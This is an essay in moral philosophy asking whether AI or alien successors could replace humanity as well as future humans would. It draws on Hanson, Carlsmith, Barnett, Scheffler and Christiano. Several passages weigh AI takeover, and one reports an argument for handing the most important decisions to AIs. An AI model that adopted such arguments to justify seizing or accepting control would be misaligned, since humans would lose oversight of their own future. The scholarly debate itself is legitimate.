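Hanson reported that most respondents to his polls worried far more about unaligned AI than about unaligned humans. They presumed that unaligned humans must still share far more of our values than unaligned AI would, but Hanson complained that they couldn't say much about why. People who answer an economist's polls on social media are hardly a random sample, so the reason they gave is more informative than how many of them held this view.

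The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge against people who fear AI as an argument in three steps. First, they fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Second, neither belief is true. Third, their extra fear is therefore best understood as arbitrary partiality towards their own group.

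Everything depends on the second step. Suppose a human-run future has probability *p* of ending up with alien values, and an AI-run future has probability *q*. Using V(b, v) as before for how good someone judges a future to be, the two futures are worth, on average,

- (1 − *p*)V(1,1) + *p*V(1,0) with humans;
- (1 − *q*)V(0,1) + *q*V(0,0) with AI.

If biology carries no weight, a future with human values is worth the same amount *G* whoever lives in it, and a future without them is worth the same amount *B*. The first line then exceeds the second by

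(*q* − *p*)(*G* − *B*).

With *G* at 100, *B* at 0, *p* at 10% and *q* at 60%, the human future scores 50 points higher, even for a judge with no attachment to the species. Hanson's comparison is meant to set both *p* and *q* to 1, which makes the gap zero. Anyone who still prefers the humans must either give weight to biology or not believe that humans could become as alien as the AI.

Hanson's respondents gave the second reason. They thought *q* was larger than *p*, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would care about humans who had lost every human value. To find out, Hanson would have to persuade them that such humans were possible and then ask again.

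Hanson suspects that the two reasons are connected. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, he observes that people who are more partial to biological humans also tend to expect slower, more bounded human change. That expectation could be wishful thinking, but it could also be the reason for their partiality, since favouring humans is a sensible rule of thumb for someone with good grounds to think they will stay recognisable. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz took roughly this second position. He defended being partial to biological humans, and agreed when Hanson asked whether he was treating biology as a proxy for other things he cared about.

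Consciousness is a third explanation. Humans with alien values would presumably still feel things, whereas a machine might not. The AI researcher Katja Grace told Hanson that a process with no experience, just trying to make a number go up, would lack whatever she cared about. Hanson answered that companies could add experience to AIs cheaply if customers wanted it. Grace doubted that it would be cheap, and thought some customers might prefer an assistant that felt nothing. The thought experiment forces a choice between the other two explanations only if the humans and the machines are both conscious.

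Rosa also has a reason that doesn't depend on what the distant humans are like. They descend from Lena, so they fulfil Rosa's wish for Lena's line to continue, even if they don't share that wish. Panickssery's *Why I am not a successionist* is close to this position. She accepts chimps evolving into humans, but not a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Human values must be very far from a chimp's, so descent seems to matter more to her than how much values differ. But this example has the same fault as her family case, because the llamas sterilise the chimps.

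Hanson argues that partiality to biological humans makes little evolutionary sense. Favouring one's family tends to spread one's genes or habits, but favouring Earth's humans over future space colonists does not, because the colonists would have the same ancestors. He thinks favouring biological minds over artificial ones is similar. AIs could carry on human habits and choices if humans accepted the AIs as their own. But Hanson's test identifies loyalties that are likely to spread, and someone may knowingly keep one that won't. Aaronson replied that he could decide which kinds of partiality to have only through moral reasoning.

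### Whether biology limits human values

If biology keeps human values within narrow bounds, Hanson's respondents were right and the test case is nearly impossible. Hanson sees no obvious limits to human values. He says cultural plasticity already lets humans hold a very wide range of values, genetic engineering will widen it, and uploads will inherit this plasticity and may add direct changes to the brain. He concedes that AI could in principle hold any values, but expects that in the shorter run it will fill social roles near humans or roles that humans once held.

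Garfinkel disagrees. He thinks that human biology creates very strong biases towards certain values, if not hard constraints, and that AI systems needn't have the same biases. Someone worried about future agents with very different and bad values therefore has good reason to worry about AI first. Hanson told Aaronson that fearing only AI requires assuming that AI will escape all reasonable bounds while some core keeps human descendants within them. The biases Garfinkel describes would create this difference even if they weren't unbreakable.

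Some readers of Hanson's work have offered evidence for limits of this kind. One argued that raising children works only because the structure of the brain constrains what they learn, so the same upbringing would not make an AI behave well. Another said that it is sadly easy to convince a human that he is Jesus, but very difficult to convince him that he is the Golden Gate Bridge. Mowshowitz added a historical argument. He wouldn't be thrilled by a galaxy-wide civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, but he would be mostly fine with it, and he thinks he would feel the same about the values of most past civilisations.

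History can't settle the matter, however. Every past culture consisted of people with much the same bodies, living by foraging, farming or, very recently, industry. We can learn from them how human brains work under those conditions, but very little about how they would work under others. Garfinkel thinks the outcome of advanced AI could be much worse by our standards than farming was by those of hunter-gatherers, so he doesn't treat the past as a safe guide either.

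The two sides also disagree about what has to survive. Grace suggested that only instrumental values, those held for the sake of something else, had changed much, while core values such as happiness had stayed the same. Hanson answered that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that people often can't tell which of their goals are fundamental. Someone who wants both to be rich and to be liked, for example, may not know which they want for the sake of the other.

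Hanson also described a series of increasingly general values. Someone may not mind if a favourite song disappears as long as hip hop survives, or if hip hop disappears as long as music does, or if music disappears as long as people still enjoy something difficult that takes skill and allows expression. He knows of no principle for where to stop. Almost any human society has kept our values if only very general ones count, but we have already lost our grandparents' values if the most specific ones count too.

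Hanson's own reassurances make it harder for him to say that human values could become completely alien. He expects laughter, anger, love, law and markets to survive in some form because they are useful to minds and societies. If they survive because they are useful, they should also survive among AIs that live under similar conditions, and neither a human future nor an AI future need be very alien. If they survive because of the human brain, we can expect them to last only among humans. The dispute between Hanson and Garfinkel is largely about how much each factor matters.

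Humans could certainly have somewhat alien values. A society without romantic love, privacy or music would be strange, but creating it would not require re-engineering the human brain. Humans who cared about nothing we care about would probably need new brains, which engineers could perhaps provide. But the more the brain has to change to remove human values, the harder it is to claim that the result is still biologically human.

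### Humans who want only paperclips

Suppose someone releases a virus that spreads around the world, harms nobody already alive, and alters every embryo conceived from then on. The children look like their parents and could have children with anyone alive today, but they want only to maximize the number of paperclips. They eat so that they can work well, and they raise families to supply the paperclip factories with workers. In a second future, these children are never born, and conscious machines with the same single aim run the factories. The two futures contain the same number of paperclips and the same amount of happiness.

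Someone who prefers the first future must be giving weight to biology, since almost nothing else supports that preference. It is hard to say what she would be glad about, because the people in that future enjoy seeing human faces only as a sign that the factory has enough workers.

Several differences between the futures can still mislead her. She may hope that someone might reverse the change and the altered children's descendants will recover, though stipulating that the change is permanent rules this out. She may also be unable to imagine a human being with only one desire. People get hungry and tired, and a person with a burned hand wants the pain to stop for reasons that have nothing to do with paperclips. To remove such desires, the virus would have to alter pain, hunger and probably much else, which raises the same problem as before, and no stipulation would make the resulting person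 easy to imagine.

These thought experiments also need to specify how happy the successors are, because a reader who pictures cheerful humans and joyless machines is comparing their welfare rather than their values or biology. In online discussions of AI, some people think a universe of paperclips could be good if whoever made them enjoyed it, while others deny that satisfying a goal amounts to happiness worth having.

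Hanson doubts that the paperclip case is worth much thought. He called the paperclip machine a cartoonish extreme because he couldn't imagine evolution favouring it. When Mowshowitz pressed him, he said he found such judgments very hard, but that vast uniformity would be pretty disappointing. Uniform humans should disappoint him just as much, since his objection doesn't depend on the successors being machines.

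Humans might come to seem like paperclip machines to one another even without a virus. In a later essay, Carlsmith examines the claim by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough agent with goals slightly different from ours could leave a future with almost nothing of worth. His examples include a future in which people never get bored and replay one ideal experience forever, and another in which everyone lives inside a machine that supplies pleasant illusions. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends endorse futures like these. If they still would on reflection, they are in effect paperclip machines relative to Yudkowsky.

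Classical and negative utilitarians are an even closer match. They have similar bodies and brains, think in similar ways and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power one group would fill the universe with bliss and the other would leave it empty. Carlsmith extends this reasoning to the absurd conclusion that nobody can trust anyone's values except her own, and not even her own after she has read a book or fallen in love. He doesn't accept that conclusion, and he thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But the utilitarian example undermines a simple appeal to biological limits, because biology may keep people similar enough to live together well but not similar enough to trust one of them with a galaxy.

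### If the drift is real

Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will have values like ours from the fact that companies will train them to fit into a human economy. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws protecting humans will keep working when AIs hold most of the hard power. But Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, that human values will drift until we would judge our descendants' world worthless, even on reflection and with full understanding.

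Hanson takes the prospect of human descendants with alien values as a reason to be less afraid of AI. Carlsmith thinks it gives anyone who cares about the future having value a second thing to fear, and a reason to exert more control over human descendants as well as machines. His logic is hard to dispute, because danger from human descendants doesn't make AI safe.

Hanson answers that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on later generations. Carlsmith replies that practically everyone is glad to have been created with the values they have. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad that we hadn't interfered. He asks instead whether the Greeks, on reflection, would have been glad to leave us alone. Perhaps someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, in which case preventing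 its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't easily use that defence, because he denies that argument has done much to change values. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and that we should copy their restraint. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified they would be.

Controlling the values of future people also has drawbacks. Hanson fears that people could prevent drift only through some form of world government, which would keep humanity in the solar system while it slowly decayed. He would rather have very strange descendants who spread to the stars. Carlsmith argues that choosing which people will exist differs from brainwashing them. If a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create a paperclipper, someone who diverts it towards a button that will create a person with ordinary morals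 has not brainwashed anybody. But Carlsmith still feels uneasy about steering the values of future people. One commenter suggested delaying large changes in values so that people might first learn to judge which changes are good. Even a million years of thought would be short compared with the billion years that Hanson has in mind.

Hanson, who asked others to accept strange descendants, has since become less calm about some kinds of drift. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he writes that he now sees his own culture as "broken" and feels betrayed by it. The topics in The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* include weak selection pressures and falling fertility, so Hanson fears a culture that fails to thrive, while Carlsmith's example is a culture that may thrive and produce nothing we value.

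Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that value drift is a reason to give AIs control. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post written as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, he says that values will change dramatically over long periods whoever is in charge. He expects the values that spread most efficiently to last, and thinks these are likely to be far from both current values and whatever moral views are right. Preventing this would mean locking in current values, which he compares to the ancient Egyptians forcing theirs on every later society. He concludes that alien values are not a drawback specific to AI control, and that people should hand the most important decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality.

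Even if drift is inevitable, it can still be a drawback. One alien future can be far worse than another, and a change that takes ten thousand years leaves many more generations with recognisable lives than one that takes ten. Bentham's Bulldog responds to the first point that reflective AIs would steer towards moral truth if there is any, and otherwise towards a reasonable compromise between human values. But his case then depends on how well the AIs reflect, which drift does not guarantee.

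He may still be right that keeping humans in charge won't preserve human values forever. If so, people who want humans to control the distant future can't defend this as a way to protect friendship, fairness or music that far ahead. They would have to want it for the sake of the humans themselves, or for the centuries before human values drift very far.

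## The ordinary replacement of one generation by the next

In about 120 years everyone alive today will be dead, and other people will run the world. Hardly anyone regards this as a disaster for humanity, although most of the deaths will be disasters for somebody. Biological continuity and value continuity are both preserved. Rosa dies, but Lena is human and cares about roughly what Rosa cared about. The case is a useful baseline because just as many people now alive will die as would die in a complete AI takeover. Someone who accepts generational replacement but objects to the takeover must be objecting to how or when people die, or to who comes next.

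### Shumanity and humanity

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett coined the word "shumanity" for the set of all humans now alive. He uses "humanity" for all the humans who could ever exist. Shumanity disappears in the normal course of events, and Barnett says its values disappear with it, while humanity and its values continue in the next generation. If AIs replaced humans, shumanity would also disappear and something new would take its place, which would make up for part of the loss. He concludes that replacement by AIs might not be much worse than replacement by future humans. He thinks the death of everyone now alive is bad in both cases.

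Barnett argues against people who want to delay AI for the sake of the distant future. They often treat AI like a giant asteroid, whose impact would deprive the universe of everything that later generations might have done. But an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid impact, would leave behind a civilisation run by AIs. Barnett grants that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay on other grounds, such as a belief that AIs won't be conscious. But he thinks the usual argument for delay rests on an unstated preference for the human species as a category.

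Barnett's claim that human values are lost in both generational turnover and AI succession is true only in a limited sense. When Rosa dies, one fewer person cares about fairness, but Lena still cares about it and can defend it. Ordinary turnover removes people but keeps most of their values. AI succession might do the same, or it might remove both the people and their values, and his comparison doesn't show which.

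Whether the AI future is "much worse" depends on whether we count the deaths of everyone now alive. Suppose those deaths have a badness of 100, and being followed by AIs instead of humans adds a further loss of 20. The AI future is then only a fifth worse than the human one. But if everyone now alive will die whatever we do, someone choosing between the two futures should ignore the 100 and decide based on the 20 alone.

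Barnett would answer that *D* isn't fixed, because AI might lengthen people's lives. He imagines a ten-year pause in AI development that cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause, and he assumes that AI-driven medicine could have saved them. For people now alive, the pause would then do far more harm than good. One critic accepted that a pause could be a bad choice if it reduced the risk this slowly and future lives didn't matter. But the critic expected a larger reduction, and cared a fair amount about humanity's survival despite thinking total utilitarianism silly.

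### Why the next generation might be different

A second critic replied that people have far better grounds to trust the next generation than to trust AIs. Children inherit similar brains from their parents and grow up in a similar culture, so they come to care about many of the same things. The critic agreed that it would be terrible if the next generation suddenly cared about almost nothing that people care about now, but thought this was very unlikely with children and quite likely with AI.

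In this reply, shared genes count as evidence about values, as they did for Hanson's poll respondents, and biology has no weight of its own. Anyone convinced that a particular AI had human values would therefore have to abandon the reply. Long-run value drift does little to weaken it, because the comparison covers a single generation.

The same critic also said that people alive now have obligations inherited from the past, and related obligations to the future. In the critic's view, contracts and inheritance extend moral concern beyond the living, and the living have no right to trade away the next generation's influence to AI systems. The critic thought such obligations were much weaker towards the very distant future, since people today don't generally borrow from or coordinate with anyone living then.

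Unlike the argument from genes and culture, this one could apply even to AIs with perfect values. Suppose Rosa's mother left her a music school. If her mother wanted the town to have music, an AI that kept the school open would honour her wish. But if she wanted her descendants to have the school, no AI could inherit it on their behalf, however well it ran it. It is less clear what the living owe to descendants who will never exist. If people peacefully choose to have no children, there are no descendants to lose an inheritance, though the dead may still have had a claim that someone should receive it.

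Barnett replied to the point about predictable values that future AIs won't be picked at random from all possible minds. Human data and training methods will shape them, so they may not differ from us as much as the critic assumed. His main answer, though, was that he had been asking whether future AIs would be worse than future humans from an impartial utilitarian point of view. A future may go badly by human values and still go well by that standard. He also asked whose values "our values" were supposed to be, since one person, the present generation and the species may all want different things. He suggested replacing "human values" with "North American values" in his critics' arguments to see how arbitrary they sounded.

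The substitution shows that Barnett's critics are partial, which they would mostly admit. One said they couldn't make sense of caring about anything except human values. Another asked why Barnett's standard wasn't arbitrary too, since it leaves out rocks and plants. Barnett replied that utilitarians leave these out because they have no well-being or preferences. He agreed that utilitarianism itself is arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view, and by then the two sides were no longer disagreeing about what AIs would be like.

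Barnett favours his family, his friends and many other people who are now alive, and is impartial only about those who don't exist yet. He finds it odd to care about the species beyond its members, and compares this to a nationalist caring more about the nation's survival than about its people.

He offers a choice to show that few people share this attachment. In one future, everyone now alive gets another hundred years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens colonise the world. In the other, everyone now alive gets two hellish years and a painful death, and new biological humans replace them. He suspects that most people would choose the first. They probably would, but that would only show that they value a century of utopia more than the survival of the species. To test whether they care about the species at all, both futures would have to give the living the same hundred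 years and painless death, and differ only in who came next.

### A world without births

Barnett points out that most people spend their time and money on themselves and their families, and very little on preserving the species. Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that people depend on humanity's survival without noticing it. By "afterlife" he means the continued existence of other people after one's own death. He asks how you would react if you knew you would live a normal lifespan but an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after you died. He thinks few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. But the asteroid would also kill everyone you love, and horror at their deaths might hide any other reaction.

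Scheffler removes those early deaths by borrowing a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Humans have become infertile, with no recorded birth in more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can still reach old age, but there will be nobody after them. In the novel, suicide rises, people lose interest even in sex, and the main character rarely gets pleasure from books, music, food or wine. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to do them and stop caring about them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture.

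Some of these losses are easy to explain. Starting cancer research that will take fifty years has little point if there will be no patients by then. Writers would lose their future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would have nobody to pass it on to. Scheffler suspects the losses would go further, because people may think of a good human life as having a place in a long chain of generations. He allows that relief from severe pain would still matter, and that friendship probably would too.

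Scheffler then compares the infertile world with the ordinary one. In both, everyone now alive will die, and at the same ages. People in the ordinary world don't treat this as a crisis, yet people in the infertile world regard their situation as a catastrophe. For the living, the only difference is that no new people will be born. Scheffler concludes that in one respect, though not in every respect, the arrival of strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. We can lead lives full of things that matter to us while knowing that we will die, but we would find this much harder if nobody were going to follow us.

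Scheffler doubts that people in the infertile world suffer only because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. He expects that people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He agrees that the fear of growing old with nobody to provide food or medical care would make things worse, but he doesn't think it fully explains their distress, because he finds it incredible that people would face the end of humanity calmly if robots could look after them.

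The infertile world can't separate biological continuity from value continuity, because it has no successors at all. It tests only whether people want someone to follow them. Scheffler asks who that should be in a footnote, where he supposes that humans are about to disappear but a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly emerge on Earth. If what matters is that our successors share our values and continue our ways of life, these persons might do just as well as humans, and humans without our values would not be adequate successors.

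He thinks most of us hope that future generations will share our most important values, but we also want humans to survive even though we know their values will change, sometimes in ways we wouldn't welcome. If humans died out, nonhuman persons might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts they would seem just as good. On the grid, he gives some weight to both values and biology.

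One of Scheffler's reasons for preferring humans is that a new species might not give us a "personalised relation to the future". If friends, children and communities outlive us, the future feels like "a party one had to leave early". Without them it feels like a gathering of strangers. But this isn't clearly a reason to want biological humans. Scheffler says the relationships needn't be with biological descendants, and the new species consists of strangers only because the scenario has them suddenly appear from nowhere. AIs that had grown up among the last humans, looked after them and remembered their names would be less like strangers. A reader who prefers humans to the new species may therefore be reacting to its lack of any lineage from us. Scheffler's imagined robots that care for the elderly don't test this either, since he describes them only as preprogrammed carers.

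### Valued things and the practice of valuing

Scheffler sees something close to a conceptual connection between valuing a thing and wanting it to survive. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, one of four commentators in Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife*, asks whether the end of humanity dismays people because they would lose the things they value or because the practice of valuing would end. According to a short reading guide to her essay, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2014), she chooses the second explanation. Some valuable things ought to end, perhaps including our own lives. Seeing new values replace old ones can be hard, but she doesn't think this explains the despair. She thinks it is worse for valuable things to end for no reason, or for bad reasons.

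Suppose Rosa loves opera and the next generation gives it up for music it likes better. Rosa may be sad, but she can understand what happened, and people still make and judge music. If an asteroid destroys every opera house instead, nobody has chosen the loss. On this view, generational turnover is bearable because someone is still there to decide what is worth keeping.

The two explanations give different verdicts on unusual successors, and Scheffler's attachment to humanity gives a third:

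| What people would mourn | Humans who value different things | Nonhumans who value what we value | Nonhumans who value different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loss of what we value | Little comfort | As good as humans with our values | Little comfort |
| The end of valuing | Acceptable if they have good reasons | Acceptable | Acceptable if they have good reasons |
| The end of humanity | Some comfort | Some comfort, but less than humans with our values | Probably less comfort still |

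Shiffrin considers a rational species that comes after humans and appreciates what we valued and why. She finds this less troubling than the end of all valuing, even though no humans survive. This species need only understand our values, not share them. An AI might understand why people loved opera and still prefer to do something else.

Paperclip makers, human or artificial, are a problem for Shiffrin's view. They act for reasons of a kind, since believing that more factories will produce more paperclips gives them a reason to build factories. Rosa would say that they gave up music for a bad reason. But if she judges their reasons by her own standards, the successors must share at least some of her values, and the second row of the table becomes more like the first. If any reason will do, even building paperclip factories continues the practice of valuing. Shiffrin needs a standard for good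 reasons that doesn't depend on what humans happen to care about, and people who doubt that such a standard exists will find her answer hard to accept.

She also asks why a world without values before humans existed troubles us less than one without values after we are gone. In one of her examples, we discover that aliens created us very recently and planted false evidence of a long human history. She thinks this would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as learning that humans have no future. If she is right, people could learn that their supposed ancestors never existed and still find plenty to live for.

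Scheffler's lectures partly support both explanations. He says that people want to preserve what they value, but also that humanity needs a future if the idea that anything matters is to stay secure in our thinking. He originally took the reaction to extinction to reveal three features of what people value: they want valued things preserved, they care about more than experiences, and they care about more than the best overall consequences. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, reads Scheffler's reply to Shiffrin as a partial retreat, in which he seems less sure that these features are fundamental to the reaction. That leaves more room for Shiffrin's explanation, and so for successors who replace our values with others.

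### Whether the infertile world is a fair test

In *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, Hiller (2023) argues that the infertile world can't show that we care more about future people than about ourselves. In that world, the living will die and nobody will follow them. Scheffler attributes the catastrophe to the absence of successors, but people may find it catastrophic only because both are true.

A proper comparison needs a world in which the living don't die at the usual age. Hiller imagines one in which they go on living for as long as we now expect humanity to last, and gives toy values to three possibilities:

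- The living go on indefinitely and new generations arrive: 11,000.
- The living die as usual and new generations arrive, as happens now: 10,000.
- The living die as usual and nobody follows, as in the novel: 100.

Value falls by 1,000 from the first to the second and by 9,900 from the second to the third. Future generations therefore seem to matter almost ten times as much as our own continued lives. But this follows only if each good adds the same amount of value whether or not the other is present.

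Hiller gives the example of a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because the traveller dies. Losing the apples first costs 10, and then losing the oranges costs 100. It would be a mistake to conclude that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples, because having only the apples might also be worth 100, in which case whichever fruit the traveller lost second would seem more valuable.

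In the same way, Scheffler's comparison leaves out a world in which the living go on indefinitely and nobody follows. Suppose people value that world at 10,500. The other three values can stay the same, but people would now prefer very long lives without successors to the present arrangement. In that case, they want successors badly only because they are going to die.

Hiller suggests asking people which of these two worlds they would choose, and suspects that many, if not most, would choose their own long lives. He admits that this is another armchair guess and recommends empirical studies. Some people might also refuse an endless life because they expect it to be tedious, which would be little evidence of how much they care about new people. Scheffler offers a different choice, between dying sooner while humanity survives and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose without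 hesitation to die sooner, but partly because he would see little point in living alone. His colleague Niko Kolodny suggested a version in which you live to old age and humanity perishes when you do. That removes the loneliness, but if humanity perishes suddenly, choosing your own long life cuts short the lives of everyone younger. Hiller's question avoids this by giving the long life to the whole generation.

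He also doubts that the story supports Scheffler's reading of it. In James's novel, people hoard goods because nobody will look after them when they are old, and this hoarding helps break society down. In Alfonso Cuarón's 2006 film version, factions keep fighting even after a baby is born. The philosopher Susan Wolf, another commentator, thinks people who knew they were the last generation could still find value in the present and live worthwhile lives.

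Hiller's criticism weakens the ranking of future people above ourselves much more than it weakens the claim that mortal people want somebody to follow them, and everyone who now faces a choice about succession is mortal. He replies that Scheffler was trying to uncover our deepest values, and that a wish which would fade if we lived much longer may not be one of them. That matters for moral psychology, but it offers little comfort to Rosa, who has perhaps fifteen years left, even if she might not have minded the end of humanity had she expected to live a million years.

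Hiller also says that future people are replaceable in a way that living people are not. He thinks it is no tragedy if one set of future people never exists and a different set, equally large and with equally good lives, exists instead. Barnett would presumably add that nothing in this reasoning requires the second set to be human. Anyone who disagrees has to appeal to biology, lineage or values to explain why future people can replace one another but AIs can't replace them.

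### Impersonal reasons to want successors

Scheffler describes people who want a personal connection to the future and want what they value to last. Cholbi argues that people with neither wish have equally strong reasons to hope that humanity continues. He imagines someone who thinks only experiences have value, wants the best overall consequences, and doesn't care whether her own values survive her.

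Even if she feared no experience of her own, she could still be distressed by the thought of the last generation, whose members would see their projects fail and might watch the people they love die one after another. She would also regret the good experiences that people would miss, because every further generation allows more time for good things to happen.

Cholbi uses a distinction from the philosopher Galen Strawson to make such a person easier to imagine. Some people see their lives as stories running from past to future. Death can leave such a story unfinished, and later generations who share the person's values may give it a kind of ending. Other people are "episodic" and have little sense that their present self existed long ago or will exist years from now. They have no story for anyone to finish, but they can still want the world to contain more good lives. Cholbi finds the first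 group's hope for later generations strangely egoistic, since it gives those generations the job of finishing someone else's story.

An episodic person's hope depends on how the later generations fare. Cholbi imagines that environmental damage is shrinking the population, and that people could keep the species going only by creating generations whose lives were barely worth living. He thinks any reasonable person would count these generations' misery as a reason to hesitate. Someone who wanted successors only to preserve her own values might have to be reminded of that misery.

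Cholbi writes about human survival, but his impersonal reasons don't depend on the successors being human. If AIs had good experiences, they would also extend the time in which value could exist, so his imagined person should welcome them in the infertile world. She might despair as deeply as anyone in James's novel on hearing that there would be no more births, then recover completely on hearing that such AIs would succeed humanity.

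## An evolved alien civilisation as successor

In 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, asked which AIs would be good successors if nobody managed to make AI do what people want. He guessed that this was the most important open question in moral philosophy, and he regarded such a successor as a fallback plan. To argue that at least some of these AIs would be good successors, he imagined a civilisation that evolves inside a computer. Its members aren't human, and nobody has given them human values.

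### Growing a civilisation in a computer

Christiano's procedure has four steps:

1. Start a simulation of Earth.
2. Wait, restarting if necessary, until evolution produces human-level intelligence and a civilisation.
3. When that civilisation is slightly less mature than ours, show its members the real world.
4. Hand them control of it.

The chosen civilisation could be less advanced than ours, because the simulation might run about a thousand times faster than real life. Its inhabitants would live through a century in about five weeks and would soon overtake us. No ecological disaster on Earth could starve them. They would also have less trouble with their own AI, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did. Christiano calls the scheme implausible as engineering and "completely insane", but he uses it only to find out what we would accept.

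These alien successors are software, as ordinary AI is. If someone prefers them to ordinary AI, the preference must be based on how the minds came about or what they are like, not on whether they are flesh and blood.

Unlike Alexander's hostile fleet, the simulated aliens receive the world as a gift. Christiano also sets aside what happens to people on Earth and asks mainly whether we would be happy with what the successors did with the other stars and galaxies. The case therefore involves no killing, but some humans may still be alive. To test biological continuity, we have to add that humans later die out peacefully.

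### The choice against extinction

By Christiano's definition, a successor is good if you would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction.

This is a demanding standard. Suppose a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. The gamble is then worth 90, so the aliens' future must be worth more than 90. This means that the absence of humans and any difference in values can together reduce the future's value by less than 10 points. The standard is higher if extinction is worth more than 0. Someone who replied to Christiano pointed out that other life might later arise and use the space we left empty. If that is worth 30, the gamble is worth 93.

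Christiano doesn't expect most unaligned AIs to do this well. He guessed that their flourishing would recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, though more thought might lower this to nothing or raise it above 90%. He finds it just as accurate to compare AIs to companies as to children, though many people make the second comparison and expect to be happy with whatever AIs do. He imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising some strange analogue of profit.

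### Why he would consider it

His simplest reason is the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty and animals in factory farms, who can offer him little in return, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would hesitate to let the people of Earth cheat the people of Alpha Centauri. Humans have all the power over whether to create an unaligned AI only because they got here first. He suggests that a good cosmic citizen might give up control to utterly alien minds rather than risk extinction to keep it.

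He would find this extremely compelling if the successors came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did. He uses the simulation to try to approximate that condition. He doubts that small departures from it would matter much, such as making planets 10% smaller than real ones or arranging a few lucky accidents to help life along.

The analogy with Alpha Centauri is imperfect, however, because any people there exist whatever we decide, while the simulated aliens exist only if we run the simulation. Until then, nobody exists to be in the reversed position. Once the simulation is running, the aliens have some claim on us under the golden rule, but so does any civilisation that we simulate and then reject, and its claim is the same.

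Christiano's other reason is that if every civilisation followed the procedure, each would give up its own planet and receive another from whoever had simulated it. He thinks this exchange, which he calls an interstellar shuffle, would be much better for everyone than a 10% risk of extinction.

Mean civilisations could exploit the shuffle by accepting a new world and keeping their old one. His remedy is to test the simulated aliens before releasing them, and hand over our world only to those who would do the same for others. If one civilisation in ten passed, finding a suitable one would take about ten attempts. Simulating particular individuals or groups as they made the important decisions might take less computation than running a whole civilisation. The aliens would have to believe they had evolved naturally, so the simulation would need a convincing sky and fossil record.

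Testing for generosity isn't enough, because aliens who would give their world to anybody might give it to a mean civilisation. We should want successors who would test their own successors in turn. One reply to Christiano noted that this is hard to predict about aliens whose societies we barely understand. Another called it manageable for anyone able to rerun evolution, because they could test the aliens in many situations and recruit some of them to explain the others.

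### Directly and indirectly good successors

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano whether he meant that a good successor is directly or indirectly good. A directly good successor does things in our part of the universe that are good by our values. An indirectly good successor may do nothing we like, but our willingness to hand control to it somehow leads to an aligned AI gaining control of some remote place.

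Suppose a thousand civilisations face Christiano's gamble, and each cares only about how many galaxies are run according to its own values. A galaxy run that way is worth 100 to it, and any other galaxy is worth 0. If they all gamble, each can expect 90. If they all join the shuffle, each loses its own galaxy but on average gains one elsewhere, so each can expect about 100. Every civilisation therefore does better if they all join the shuffle than if they all gamble, even if it thinks the others' way of life is worthless.

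The civilisations never communicate, so it isn't obvious how a civilisation could benefit from its own generosity. Christiano appeals to updateless decision theory, which recommends the policy that would have looked best before you knew which position you would occupy. A civilisation that might have been either the simulator or the simulated would choose a policy of handing over, provided others reason the same way.

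He thinks the bargain should also attract people who count only the ordinary effects of their actions, because they have little reason to be sure that they are the simulators. If they are in a simulation and somebody is testing their kindness, generosity may get them out, depending on how well the testers can tell kindness from a good imitation.

If the aliens are only indirectly good, accepting them is a strategy for getting what we value elsewhere. Rosa, who loves opera and wants her granddaughter Lena's family to continue, might think a galaxy of aliens without music or fairness was worth nothing, and still let them have it because she expected somebody to do the same for people like her. Her choice would then reflect her views on decision theory and on how common civilisations are. To learn whether she values the aliens' future itself, we would have to ask her again after telling her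 that there are no other civilisations and that she is certainly not in a simulation.

Christiano accepted Dai's distinction and was weakly inclined to care more about indirectly good successors, but he thought the line between direct and indirect goodness was blurred. Dai also worried about double counting. Someone who wants to be kind to aliens might treat that feeling as evidence that the aliens' flourishing is valuable, then use decision theory to justify the same kindness again. Christiano replied that the golden rule was an intuition he had before he separated values from decision theory. The intuition would be weaker evidence about what he values if decision theory turned out to explain it.

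### Whether the aliens are secretly like us

Another person objected that anyone who gives the universe to the aliens is hoping that they will be more or less friendly by human standards. We can value someone's pleasure without enjoying the same things, but hardly anyone would welcome successors who wanted to suffer as much as possible or were motivated only by hatred. On this view, nobody can describe a worthwhile alien civilisation without assuming that its values match ours at some level.

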